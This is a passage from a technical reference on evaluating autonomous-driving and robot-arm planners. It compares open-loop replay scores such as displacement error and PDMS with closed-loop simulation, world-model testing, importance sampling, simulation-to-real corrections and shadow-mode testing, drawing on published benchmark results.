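A planner can also get a low error without seeing the road. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested a network on the nuScenes dataset that received the car's speed, acceleration, heading and a driving command, but no camera images. Its average error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 and 0.46 for two leading camera-based planners, VAD and UniAD. This was possible because 73.9% of the dataset is straight driving. The network's plans crossed the kerb more often than UniAD's (2.93% compared with 1.59%). VAD planned almost as well when given blank images, which suggests that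 it relied on the car's speed much as the delivery robot in the theory section did.

Predictors have a related problem, because a new predictor changes what the car does, and on the road that also changes how other drivers behave. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Wu, Phong and colleagues (2023) call the difference between the resulting traffic and the recorded traffic the dynamics gap. They ran eight predictors under two planners in a simulator and scored the driving for safety, speed and comfort.

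With a simple planner, the correlation between forecast error on a fixed dataset and driving score was 0.00. With a more sophisticated planner it was +0.65, so less accurate predictors tended to accompany better driving. When the researchers measured forecast error in the traffic that resulted from using each predictor, the correlations became −0.61 and −0.31, so lower error tended to accompany better driving, as expected. These estimates are rough because they come from only eight predictors, and an approximate 95% interval for the −0.61 correlation runs from −0.92 to 0.17.

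Computing time explained part of the difference. When the sophisticated planner had to act in real time, it scored 0.75 with a constant-velocity predictor that took about a millisecond per forecast, and 0.53 with a slower predictor that took about a quarter of a second. With 30 times as long to plan, the scores were 0.76 and 0.68. Prediction error calculated from a recording doesn't include the effect of computing time, so evaluators have to time the predictor separately on the computer that the vehicle will use.

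### A score for safety and progress

A replay test can also calculate where a plan would take the car and what it would hit, instead of how far it departs from a human path. *NAVSIM* (2024) gives a planner real sensor data from one moment and takes its plan for the next four seconds. A simple model of the car then follows the plan while all other road users move exactly as they did in the recording. The resulting score, PDMS, is

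PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

Its terms are:

- NC, for collisions, which is 1 if the car causes none, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits a road user;
- DAC, which is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it leaves it;
- EP, the car's progress along the route as a share of what a safe reference planner could achieve;
- TTC, which is 1 if the car always stays more than a set time away from a collision, and otherwise 0;
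- C, which is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfortable limits, and otherwise 0.

The collision and road terms multiply everything else, so good progress cannot make up for a crash. A plan with 80% progress and full marks elsewhere scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. The same plan scores 0.46 if it hits a traffic cone and 0 if it hits a pedestrian. A car that stands still when it could have moved safely can score (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.58, so the formula penalises inaction much less than a collision.

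*NAVSIM* also leaves out easy scenes. Over all the recordings, a car that kept a constant speed and heading scored 79%, and the human drivers scored 91%. After the benchmark's developers removed scenes that the car could handle this way and scenes in which the human path scored badly, the car scored 22% and the human drivers 95%.

This replay test is still open-loop, because the planner is given one moment and never has to respond to the results of its plan. A lane change that cuts in close ahead of another car can look safe only because that car keeps to its recorded path.

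The correlation of 0.90 in the opening section is between PDMS and the driving score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, for eight planners. The driving score combines route completion with penalties for infractions. For the seven planners with published displacement errors, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few planners. The values in the paper's table give −0.14 instead. UniAD had the lowest error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score.

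Among the parts of PDMS, progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, while the collision term had only 0.45. The lower figure does not mean collisions are unimportant, because all eight planners scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on the collision term, which left little variation to correlate with the driving score.

The sample is too small to establish how much better PDMS is than displacement error. The approximate 95% interval is 0.5 to 0.98 for PDMS's correlation of 0.90, and −0.9 to 0.5 for displacement error's correlation of −0.36. These data do not quite rule out a correlation of −0.9 for displacement error, which would make it as good a guide as PDMS. The two correlations also come from different sets of planners, with only three in common, and from different closed-loop rules. Hydra-NeXt, for example, scored 65.9 under the rules used for displacement error and 73.9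 under those used for PDMS.

Taking scores from published tables adds further uncertainty. The planners differ in their sensors, networks and training data. Most closed-loop results also come from a single run, although the same planner's score can vary by about 5 points between runs. Several planners ranked next to each other differ by less than that.

The paper's main example of a cautious planner that lost ground in closed loop is SafeDrive, which ranked third on PDMS and fifth on driving score. Caution may have contributed to the drop, but the published scores do not show that it did. SafeDrive's progress score was higher than those of the two planners that overtook it, and the rules for this comparison relax the time limit and report slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the driving score.

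### Synthetic states near the recorded path

Ordinary replay never tests whether a planner can recover from a small mistake, because every input comes from the recorded path. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) reconstructed each recorded scene in three dimensions and generated camera images from beside, ahead of and behind that path. The new positions were up to two metres to either side of where the human driver was after four seconds. They generated all the images before testing any planner.

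The test has two stages. The planner first makes a four-second plan from the real images, which gives a score s₁ and an endpoint x̂. It then makes a new plan from each synthetic position xᵢ, which gives a score s₂ᵢ. The final score is

s = s₁ × Σ ŵᵢ s₂ᵢ, with ŵᵢ proportional to exp(−‖xᵢ − x̂‖²/2σ²),

where the weights ŵᵢ add up to 1 and σ sets how quickly they fall with distance. The positions closest to the endpoint of the planner's own plan therefore count most. If a planner drifts to the left in the first stage, its final score depends mainly on how well it drives from a position to the left.

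Cao and colleagues compared this score with closed-loop results in nuPlan for 83 planners. The linear correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a one-stage test. Displacement error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop results. The method needed an average of 13 plans per scenario, compared with 80 for closed-loop simulation, but preparing each scene took one to two hours of computing.

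The 83 planners are variants of five designs, so the sample is less varied than 83 separate designs would be. The replay score and the nuPlan score also use similar rules for collisions, progress and comfort, which probably raises the correlation between them. Cao and colleagues do not claim a link with performance on real roads.

One experiment separates the effect of the artificial images from that of the new positions. A planner trained only on real images scored 62.3 on real views, 61.0 on synthetic copies of the same views, and 44.2 on synthetic views from displaced positions. The artificial images alone lowered its score by only 1.3 points, so most of the drop probably came from its difficulty in driving from unfamiliar positions, which a test on the recorded path would have missed.

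### Agreement within one family of models

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, found a more encouraging relationship when it changed only the scale of a model. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same basic design, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, using a dataset of 447,000 hours of human driving. Training loss and distance from recorded paths both fell steadily as model size, data and computing power increased together.

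They then trained the models briefly to follow a route and tested them in 30-second closed-loop simulations. Some of the other road users in these simulations replayed recordings and others could react. The number of failed scenarios followed the curve

η(C) = aC^b + K,

where C is the amount of computation used in the main training, b is negative and K is a floor that more computation would not remove. Better imitation and better closed-loop results therefore went together. Before the test, Baniodeh and colleagues adjusted the planners so that all were about equally assertive, which prevented differences in driving style from affecting the comparison.

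The definition of failure explains part of the agreement. A scenario counted as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The last two conditions measure imitation, so a model that imitates better should fail less often. The combined count does not show whether collisions also fell.

These results are compatible with the reversals in other studies. Training one design with more data and computation tends to improve both its imitation and its driving, while its inputs, its way of choosing a plan and its typical faults stay much the same. Planners of different designs can differ in all three, which can change the success rate without a matching change in error. The table illustrates this with hypothetical figures for two designs.

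| Design | Demonstrations | Imitation error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5.0 | 40% |
| A | 100 | 4.0 | 60% |
| A | 200 | 3.0 | 80% |
| B | 50 | 2.5 | 10% |
| B | 100 | 2.0 | 20% |
| B | 200 | 1.5 | 30% |

Within each design, versions with lower error succeed more often, so the rank correlation between error and success rate is −1. Across all six versions it is +0.54, because design B imitates the recordings more closely but often fails for another reason, such as never starting. Cowling's results have this pattern.

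*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* credits Waymo with showing that the relationship between open-loop metrics and closed-loop driving does not hold across designs. But the Waymo study, by Baniodeh and colleagues, tested only one design. They suggest that earlier comparisons of different models found no relationship because the models differed in architecture, size and training objective.

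Agreement is not guaranteed within a family of planners either. Ordinary error ranked the five VLA versions almost backwards, even though they shared one design and differed only in the amount of training data. Cowling's four SmolVLA checkpoints differed even less, and their errors did not indicate how often each would start. Scores that include safety and progress seem to carry over between designs better than displacement error does. However, the evidence comes from eight planners in one comparison and variants of five designs in another, and all of the closed-loop results are from simulators.

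A team can check whether replay scores track closed-loop performance for its own planner by running several versions in closed loop and comparing the results with their replay scores. If the two agree, replay can help the team choose which later versions of the same design to test further. The team should repeat the check when it changes the architecture, action-chunk length or data collection method, since any of these can change how the planner behaves once its own actions determine what it sees.

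## Closed-loop simulation

Closed-loop simulation can reveal compounding errors and failures to start, which replay misses. Researchers can run thousands of trials, including dangerous ones, and start each from exactly the same state. How well the results apply to a real robot depends on how closely the simulator behaves like the robot's surroundings.

### One simulated trial

Evaluators compare two planners by running both from the same list of starting states. They also fix the random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as when a pedestrian appears or which actions a policy samples. A shared seed keeps two runs identical only until the planners first act differently. Evaluators should therefore repeat the runs from each starting state with several seeds and average the results.

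The simulator then carries out the actions in small steps. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tests policies on a simulated copy of a low-cost robot arm. The physics advances 240 times a second and the policy acts 30 times a second, so each action lasts for eight physics steps. Simulations of slow agents, including this one, commonly pause while the model computes, which hides how much the delay would hurt performance.

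Software between the planner and the vehicle can also change the result. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examines Bench2Drive, the closed-loop driving benchmark from the previous section. The benchmark's default controller can override the planner's steering and steer towards the next target point on the route, so the score may partly reflect steering the planner did not choose.

Other road users in a simulation may or may not react to the car. In non-reactive traffic, as in NAVSIM, they follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so the vehicle behind may hit the car if it brakes earlier than the recorded driver did. In reactive traffic, which *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* lists as a feature of Bench2Drive, a model controls the other road users, and they can brake or give way. If they give way too readily, a planner that forces its way into gaps will look safe. Running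 the same planner in both kinds of traffic shows how much the result depends on this choice, but not which kind is closer to how real drivers behave.

Each run also needs rules for when it ends. Hickok counts a run as a success only if the required condition holds for five seconds, so an object that briefly passes through the right place does not count. Most tasks time out after 30 seconds. In the driving study *WZPlanner* (2026), a run that ends because the car crashes, gets stuck or leaves its route still counts, with its penalised score. If the simulator fails, the run restarts with the same settings and seed. Without a rule for failed runs, evaluators could raise a planner's average by discarding the runs in which it got stuck.

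Four logs keep the quantities in this reference apart:

- The forecast log holds each forecast and what then happened, so that evaluators can calculate the error on the states this planner reached.
- The task log holds the progress made, the time taken and the reason the run ended.
- The gate log holds each proposal, the gate's decision and the action that the robot carried out.
- The harm log holds contacts, forces and damage, taken from the simulator's true state and not from the gate's own map.

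*DriveHierarchy* (2026) multiplies route, safety and efficiency terms into one driving score. It also records each term separately, along with a list of safety events and the reason the scenario ended. For robot arms, *OopsieVerse* (2026) calculates damage such as breakage, burning and spills. Its damage models are approximations, so the calculated damage can differ from real damage.

### Bench2Drive's driving score

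Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, test planners on 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, covering 44 types of situation. The driving score is

DS = (1/n) Σ RC_i × Π p_ij,

where n is the number of routes, RC_i is the percentage of route i that the car completed, and p_ij is the penalty factor for its j-th infraction on that route. *SafeDrive* (2026) lists the factors. Each collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50, each collision with a vehicle by 0.60, and each red light that the car runs by 0.70. A run ends early if the car strays more than 30 metres from the route or stands idle for 180 seconds.

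| Route completed | Infractions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | One pedestrian collision | 100 × 0.50 = 50 |
| 50% | None | 50 |
| 100% | Two red lights | 100 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 49 |

The combined score is the same for a car that hits a pedestrian and a car that stops halfway without hitting anyone, and it is lower for a car that runs two red lights. Evaluators therefore need to report route completion and the number of each type of infraction alongside the combined score.

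The formula can also reward stopping. A car that stops after driving 60% of a long route without an infraction scores 60. If it continues to the end but hits two vehicles, it scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.60, or 36. According to *SimLingo* (2025), this happens only on long routes and does not affect Bench2Drive.

Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes that the car finishes in time without any infraction. The success rate and the driving score can rank planners differently. In *WZPlanner*'s tests in road-work zones, the planner with the highest driving score did not have the highest success rate.

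Speed should be measured separately, because driving slowly makes it easier to react to other road users. Bench2Drive reports it as Efficiency, outside the driving score. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes Efficiency as the car's speed relative to nearby traffic, averaged over 20 checkpoints along the route. Bench2Drive's comfort measure is less useful. Across eight planners, *Comfortably Stuck* found a correlation of 0.97 between comfort and time spent standing still. Measuring comfort over distance lowered the correlation to 0.06.

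### What different simulators get wrong

A physics simulator calculates motion from equations, using values for mass, friction and the shapes of objects. It can repeat a run exactly and report every contact. But small errors in friction or shape can change whether a grasp holds, and some simulators leave out whole classes of behaviour. All of Hickok's simulated objects are rigid, for example, so his benchmark cannot test how a policy handles cloth. Simulated images may also differ from real camera images, which can cause a policy that plans from images to make mistakes.

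Other simulators reconstruct a real scene from photographs or scans. This makes the images more realistic, but the reconstruction may be wrong where the camera had a poor view, and a surface can look right while the simulated robot touches it in the wrong place. In *R2S-EGO* (2026), which used a humanoid robot and chairs, policies trained in scenes reconstructed with GaussGym succeeded in 87.2% of simulated runs but only 10.0% of real ones. Policies trained in *R2S-EGO*'s own reconstructions succeeded in 97.6% of simulated runs and 82.5% of real ones. The experiment did not separate the effect of better images from that of better collision surfaces.

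A learned world model that generates camera images needs no hand-built scene, but its output is not guaranteed to obey physics. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 200 works and describes objects that appear or vanish without cause, shapes that drift during long runs, implausible contacts, and identical actions that produce different results at different times. Only six of the 163 systems it examines let other software query object states or physical parameters during a run. With most of the others, an evaluator would have to judge harm from the generated images, which do not record contact forces.

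### Checks against real robots

Researchers can check a simulator by running the same policies from matched starts in simulation and in reality, then comparing success rates, policy rankings and kinds of failure. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), the researchers matched the starts by choosing object positions in simulation and rendering them from the real camera's viewpoint as a guide for laying out the physical scene. In larger simulated tests, simulated and real success had a correlation of at least 0.897.

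Hickok ran five policies on a simulated arm and the real one, and the policies ranked in the same order on both. Two rankings of five policies would match by chance one time in 120. But the simulator overstated every policy's success by 9 to 31 points.

A simulator can rank two planners correctly and still misstate the task benefit of switching to the new one. If it overstates the old planner's success rate by 9 points and the new planner's by 31, it overstates the benefit by 22 points.

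Hickok compared the kinds of failure in two versions of the VLA GR00T N1.6, one trained only on simulated data and the other only on real data. Across the benchmark's 15 combinations of task and object group, the two versions' success rates had a correlation of 0.86, so much the same conditions were difficult for both. They also failed in similar ways.

Simulators can also understate success. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports these results for a task of stacking dishes:

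| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |

The simulator showed a 30-point gap between π0 and π0.5 where the real robot showed none, but it did not reverse any real difference. *SimFoundry* and Hickok both report the mean maximum rank violation, which measures how serious the ranking errors are. It takes the largest difference in real success rate between each policy and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all policies. Swapping policies with real success rates of 40% and 80% therefore adds much more than swapping policies at 40% and 42%. The measure is zero for the dish-stacking task and for Hickok's five policies.

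A simulator that ranks policies accurately in one setting may not do so in another. SIMPLER, a widely used simulator for robot arms, ranked policies well in its original tests. But Hickok cites a later comparison of five policies, using three simulators and 1,115 real runs, in which SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the ranking from the real runs.

There is much less evidence on safety violations. In tests by Peng and colleagues, violation rates in simulation and on hardware hardly agreed, although one policy had the same type of accident in both, knocking over the object in front of the drawer before opening it. *OopsieVerse* offers indirect support for simulated damage. On a real arm, a policy trained on episodes filtered for damage behaved 60% more safely than one trained without the filter. This suggests that the simulated damage was good enough to improve training, but it does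 not establish that the simulator predicts how often a given policy will break something. For now, simulation is more useful for finding ways a robot can cause harm than for estimating how often it will.

### Learned world models as test environments

*ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests policies inside a learned world model. The policy receives a real image of the starting scene and chooses a chunk of actions. The world model then generates the resulting camera views and joint positions, which the policy uses to choose its next actions. Three policies each attempted four tasks, both in the world model and on a real robot.

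Across the 12 policy-task pairs, the correlation between generated and real success rates was 0.95 for ProWorld, 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World, another world model. If the pairs are independent, the approximate 95% intervals are 0.83 to 0.99 for ProWorld, 0.16 to 0.90 for Cosmos 3 Nano and −0.30 to 0.76 for Ctrl-World. ProWorld's advantage is fairly clear over Ctrl-World but less certain over Cosmos 3 Nano.

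Part of the correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between tasks, which are easier to predict than differences between policies on the same task. The real success rates are also rough, because the 200 real runs provide only about 17 per pair. Before the test, ProWorld received extra training on recordings from the same robot and tasks, so the result may not apply to a new robot without similar data.

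Correlation also says nothing about whether the success rates are at the right level. The fitted line for ProWorld is

generated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.53,

with both rates in percent. For a policy that always fails in reality, the line predicts about 10.5% success in the generated world. For one that always succeeds, it predicts about 92.5%. The two rates are equal at about 58.5%, so ProWorld tends to flatter policies below that level and understate those above it. A real difference of 20 points between two policies shrinks to about 16.

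One cause is that the model can generate a successful lift after a missed grasp, because successful demonstrations contain few examples of what follows a mistake. Wang, Yan and colleagues replayed successful runs in a physics simulator with the gripper shifted out of position, and trained ProWorld on the resulting failures. Without this data, the fitted line for success in the generated runs was 0.76 times real success plus 18.41, so a policy that always fails would have appeared to succeed about 18% of the time. The correlation alone would hardly have revealed this problem, since it was already 0.93. A vision-language model judged success in the generated runs, and its mistakes may also contribute to the remaining 10.5 points.

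Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, also found that world models overstate success. They trained five versions of π0.5 on different shares of a dataset, from 10% to 100%, and ran them in two world models and in RoboTwin, a physics simulator. Both world models gave consistently higher success rates than RoboTwin. The rates in Ctrl-World correlated strongly with those in RoboTwin, while the rates in Cosmos-Predict 2.5 correlated less strongly.

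Ctrl-World's good result here does not contradict its poor one in the ProWorld study. Shang and colleagues trained it on RoboTwin data before using it to predict results in RoboTwin, and their five policies differed only in the amount of training data. Predictions that match RoboTwin results may not match those on a real robot.

Video quality was a poor guide to how well models planned a robot's actions. Shang and colleagues combined 16 measures of generated video into one score, which correlated at 0.83 with human ratings but only 0.36 with success in planning. The second figure comes from just six models. Hou and colleagues similarly argue that a plausible predicted future has limited value for closed-loop decisions if it does not match the robot's action.

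### Scoring a planner inside its own model

A planner tends to choose plans that its model overrates, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If evaluators score the planner inside the same model, the errors that led it to choose those plans also raise its score.

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that each have a true success rate of 60%, using a model whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 8 points. The planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate, which is about 2.5 standard deviations too high, or about 80% (see the theory section). A second model with unrelated errors would estimate 60% on average for the same plan.

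The test environment should be separate from the planner's model. Using a different network is not always enough, because two world models trained on the same recordings may make the same mistakes. A physics simulator is a better check on a planner that uses a learned model, because its faults are likely to differ from the model's. A policy can also learn to exploit the simulator it trains in. This may have contributed to the gap between 87.2% and 10.0% in the humanoid experiment, where the simulated tests used the training scenes.

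### Weighting rare scenarios

Dangerous situations are rare, so evaluators often include more of them in tests than a robot would normally encounter. *ROBOGATE* (2026), for example, concentrates its simulated tests near the boundary between conditions where a robot arm succeeds and those where it fails. This finds failures efficiently, but the share of failed tests is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

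In the following hypothetical example, another car cuts in sharply in 1% of real trips but in half of the simulated ones.

| Planner | Collisions in ordinary trips | Collisions in cut-ins | Average over the tests | Weighted by real frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 20% | 10.05% | 0.30% |
| B | 0.5% | 10% | 5.25% | 0.60% |

Planner B looks about twice as safe in the tests, but planner A would collide about half as often on the road. The general estimate of the collision rate is

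(1/m) Σ [p(x_i)/q(x_i)] c_i,

where m is the number of simulated trips, p(x_i) is the probability of scenario x_i in real use, q(x_i) is its probability in the test, and c_i is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. In the example, each cut-in has a weight of 0.01/0.50, or 0.02, and each ordinary trip a weight of 0.99/0.50, or 1.98.

This method, called importance sampling, lets evaluators study many cut-ins without exaggerating their frequency. It cannot account for scenarios that the test leaves out, and the real frequencies are often uncertain. Evaluators should also report the result for each scenario, because planner A's 20% collision rate in cut-ins is a serious weakness however the scenarios are weighted. An average over Bench2Drive's 44 types of situation counts them all equally, so it does not estimate performance on ordinary roads.

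### Correcting simulated estimates with real runs

A small number of real runs can correct the level of a simulated success rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, draw n + N starting set-ups from the conditions of interest, simulate all of them, and choose n at random for real trials as well. Their estimate of real success is

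μ̂ = (1/(n + N)) Σ f_i + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i),

where f_i is the simulated result for set-up i and Y_i the real one. The first sum covers all the simulations, and the second covers only the set-ups with both results.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. Evaluators also test 50 of those set-ups on the real robot, and in these the policy succeeds 42 times in simulation and 33 times in reality. The correction is (33 − 42)/50, or −18 percentage points, which gives an estimated real success rate of 62%. The real runs alone would suggest 66%, but those 50 set-ups were slightly easier than average, since the policy succeeded in 84% of them in simulation.

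With many simulations, the remaining uncertainty comes mainly from the differences Y_i − f_i between paired real and simulated results. The method helps when these differences vary less than the real results do. If the real and simulated results have equal variance, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them. The real trials must be chosen at random, because a correction measured only on easy set-ups may not apply to hard ones.

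Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that picked up objects. They used 60 objects with paired real and simulated results, plus up to 700 more with simulated results only. For a policy whose paired results had a correlation of 0.72, the average width of the 90% interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.160 on a scale from 0 to 1. Matching that width with real trials alone would have required roughly a third more objects. In their experiments with moderate or high correlation, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%. When the correlation was about −0.05, there was no reduction, however many simulations they added.

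The experiment used two methods to improve the pairing between real and simulated trials. The policy used the same random seed in the real world and in simulation, and each simulated result was averaged over 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square around the real one, so that one lucky or unlucky grasp mattered less. Most of the additional simulated objects came from a different collection. This is a weakness because the guarantee requires them to come from the same mix of objects as the real trials, and they did so only approximately.

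*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies a related method to reconstructed scenes. It calculates one confidence interval for the simulated average and another for the correction, then adds them. Adding the intervals keeps the guarantee but usually gives a wider interval than Badithela and colleagues' combined calculation.

The correction is much less useful for rare harm. If 60 real runs contain no collision, the true collision rate could be as high as about 5% at 95% confidence. Simulated collisions cannot narrow that range much without enough real collisions to show how closely the two agree.

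## Shadow mode: running the planner without letting it act

In shadow mode, the new planner runs live during the robot's ordinary work, but its proposals go into a log instead of to the motors, so they cannot hurt anyone. The test uses the robot's real sensors, computer and surroundings, which a simulator has to imitate. It is still an open-loop test because the proposals never take effect.

Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner described the method for cars in 2015 under the name Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO). A virtual automated vehicle receives input from a real car's sensors but cannot control its steering or brakes (Wang, 2021, *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*). A human driver or an older automated system controls the real car, and this driver and the virtual vehicle make their decisions at the same time and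 independently.

Shadow mode can cover far more situations than a test fleet. Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation*, estimate that showing highly automated driving to be significantly safer than human driving would take hundreds of millions of incident-free test kilometres. They propose running the new function in customers' cars, to use a fraction of the billions of kilometres people drive each year.

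### The set-up and its logs

In each cycle, the active controller and the shadow planner receive the same timestamped sensor data, but only the active controller moves the robot. The shadow planner produces a forecast and a plan, and a copy of the run-time gate checks the plan without enforcing the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a short program for shadow mode that converts each live record into an observation, runs the new policy on it and compares the resulting action with the active controller's.

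| What the log holds | What evaluators can calculate |
|---|---|
| Each forecast, and what the sensors later recorded | Live forecast error |
| The proposed plan and the action carried out | How often and how far the two controllers disagreed |
| The gate's verdict on each plan | Share of proposals accepted unchanged |
| When the data arrived and when the plan was ready | Computing delay, including the slowest cases |

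If the two controllers run on separate computers, their clocks have to agree. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, a clock error of 100 milliseconds looks like a 2-metre difference in position. *VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that mixes real and simulated traffic and offers several ways to align clocks. The ordinary network protocol is accurate to 10 milliseconds, or 20 cm at this speed, while a more precise protocol and satellite time are accurate to within 50 nanoseconds.

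A car cannot store or transmit everything its sensors record, so Wang's design uses a ring buffer, a memory in which new data overwrites the oldest. When a trigger fires, for instance because a danger index has risen too high, the system can save both the event and the seconds before it.

Engineers can also run a single component in shadow. In the *Sim2Real-AD* road tests, the learned planner drove the car while the reward models that had guided its training ran in shadow. The researchers could then compare the models' risk estimates with the car's behavior.

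### What shadow mode measures directly

Evaluators can easily measure live forecast error for a model that predicts other people's paths. But a world model forecasts what would follow from a particular action, so they can check that forecast only when the controller in charge happened to take that action.

Shadow mode's clearest advantage over replay is in measuring computing time, provided that the planner runs on the robot's own computer with its normal workload. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres while a planner spends a quarter of a second on a plan. The shadow planner must not slow down the controller in charge, so engineers need to measure the computing time of both.

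Shadow mode also allows a well-matched comparison of gate passage. If the same gate checks both controllers' proposals in every cycle, each pair of results comes from the same situation.

A shadow-mode log cannot include the planner's task success or collisions, because the planner never controls the robot. The absence of collisions is therefore not evidence that the planner is safe, even after a million kilometres in shadow mode.

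### Why errors do not build up

Suppose a car's shadow planner has a small fault. In each 0.1-second cycle, its steering would take the car 2 cm too far to the left, and it does not correct for being off-centre. The driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane.

1. The planner receives an image from the middle of the lane and proposes a path that ends 2 cm to the left.
2. The computer logs the proposal, and the driver stays in the middle.
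3. In the next cycle the planner again receives an image from the middle of the lane, as if its first mistake had never happened, and again proposes a path that ends 2 cm to the left.

After five seconds, the log holds 50 errors of 2 cm each. If the planner had been steering, these errors would have added up, leaving the car a metre out of position. The driver in effect resets the planner ten times a second, so shadow mode cannot reveal the compounding errors described in the theory section.

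The same resetting can hide a planner that would never set off on its own, like the motionless arm in Cowling's experiments. In shadow mode, such a planner's output differs from the driver's actions for a moment at each start. Once the driver has pulled away, the planner receives input from a moving car and may propose sensible actions for the rest of the trip.

A planner that has learned to repeat the last action, like the delivery robot in the theory section, also looks better in shadow mode than it should, because the action it repeats is the driver's.

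The controller in charge also determines which situations arise. A careful driver leaves a long gap to the car ahead, so the log contains few moments that require hard braking. A planner that follows more closely would need to brake hard more often, and shadow mode gives little evidence of whether it can. This bias is smaller when the controller in charge is the previous version of the planner and behaves much like the new one.

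### Disagreement with the acting controller

A planner in shadow mode can disagree with the human driver without making a mistake, because there are often several good ways to drive and sometimes the driver is wrong. Suppose the planner disagrees with drivers 400 times in a week, and reviewers judge that both choices were safe in 300 cases, the driver's was worse in 60 and the planner's was worse in 40. Counting all 400 disagreements as planner errors would overstate the planner's mistakes tenfold.

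The count also depends on how evaluators define disagreement. If the planner would brake half a second later than the driver, that counts as a disagreement under a strict threshold but not under a loose one. A fall in disagreements over a few months may only mean that the planner has become more like the drivers, including in their bad habits.

Agreement can hide errors too. If the driver and the planner both follow the car ahead too closely, a system that saves data only when the two differ will miss the error. The trade publication 42how describes the conventional understanding of shadow mode as a system of this kind, in which a mismatch with the driver marks the scene as an extreme case and triggers an upload. This is a sensible way to find scenes worth studying, but evaluators who want an error rate also need a random sample of the scenes in which the two agreed.

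Interventions by test drivers raise a similar difficulty. Wachenfeld (2017), in *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving*, counts interventions due to danger separately from accidents and says they need further processing because nobody knows how severe the accident would have been. To find out which disagreements matter in shadow mode, evaluators have to estimate what would have happened if the planner had acted.

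### Simulating onward from the disagreement

One way to estimate how the planner would have performed in control is to copy the real scene into a simulator when the planner disagrees with whatever is controlling the robot, then let the planner take over. Its errors can then build up. The simulation starts from a situation that really occurred, but everything after that depends on the simulator.

The virtual car's position soon differs from the real car's, but the sensors still record from the real car. VAAFO therefore recalculates the positions of detected objects relative to the virtual car. If a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead of the real car and the virtual car has driven 5 metres further, the pedestrian is 15 metres ahead of the virtual car. This method cannot add objects that were hidden from the real car but would have been visible from the virtual one. A planner that works from camera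 images also needs synthetic images from the virtual car's position.

Wang therefore treats the lifetime of a virtual vehicle, and how often a new one starts, as key settings. A virtual car that restarts every half-second has little time to make a chain of mistakes, but one that runs for 30 seconds may end up on a different street from the sensors that supply its data.

Other road users are a harder problem, because they reacted to the real car. Koenig and colleagues try to solve it in four steps:

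1. They combine the sensor data into a model of the scene and add what the sensors recorded in the following moments.
2. They use this later data to identify what each surrounding driver intended to do.
3. They start a simulation from the real scene, in which the other drivers pursue those intentions but react to the planner's car.
4. They check the result for mistakes by the planner and add up the distance it drove safely.

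In a later account, *Overview of HAD validation and passive HAD as a concept* (2018), Koenig, Witzlsperger and colleagues fit a separate driver model to each surrounding road user. The 2017 paper reports results for parts of the method, identifying intentions and assessing danger, but these do not establish that the final figure for safe distance is right.

The published tests of VAAFO are also demonstrations. *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) describes applying it to two simulated cases and one real one, and reports that the triggers could identify critical scenarios while the car was driving. *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles* (Wang, Storms and colleagues, 2024) describes field experiments in which pedestrians crossed a road at different levels of danger. Running several virtual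 cars at once from different starting states uncovered unsafe scenarios that a single virtual car would have been less likely to meet, especially ones involving objects that the sensors had wrongly detected. These experiments support using VAAFO to find faults, but estimating a collision rate would require evidence that the simulated outcomes match real ones.

A case from Cui and colleagues shows how much a simulated result can depend on one assumption, here that another car will give way. A real car was turning left at a T-junction when the safety driver judged the risk too high, took over and slowed down to let an oncoming car pass at 19 km/h. The planner was not in shadow mode, but the platform then simulated what it would have done, as in a shadow-mode test. In the simulation, the planner went first with less braking, and the oncoming car slowed down to let it through. Cui and colleagues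 conclude that the takeover was inappropriate.

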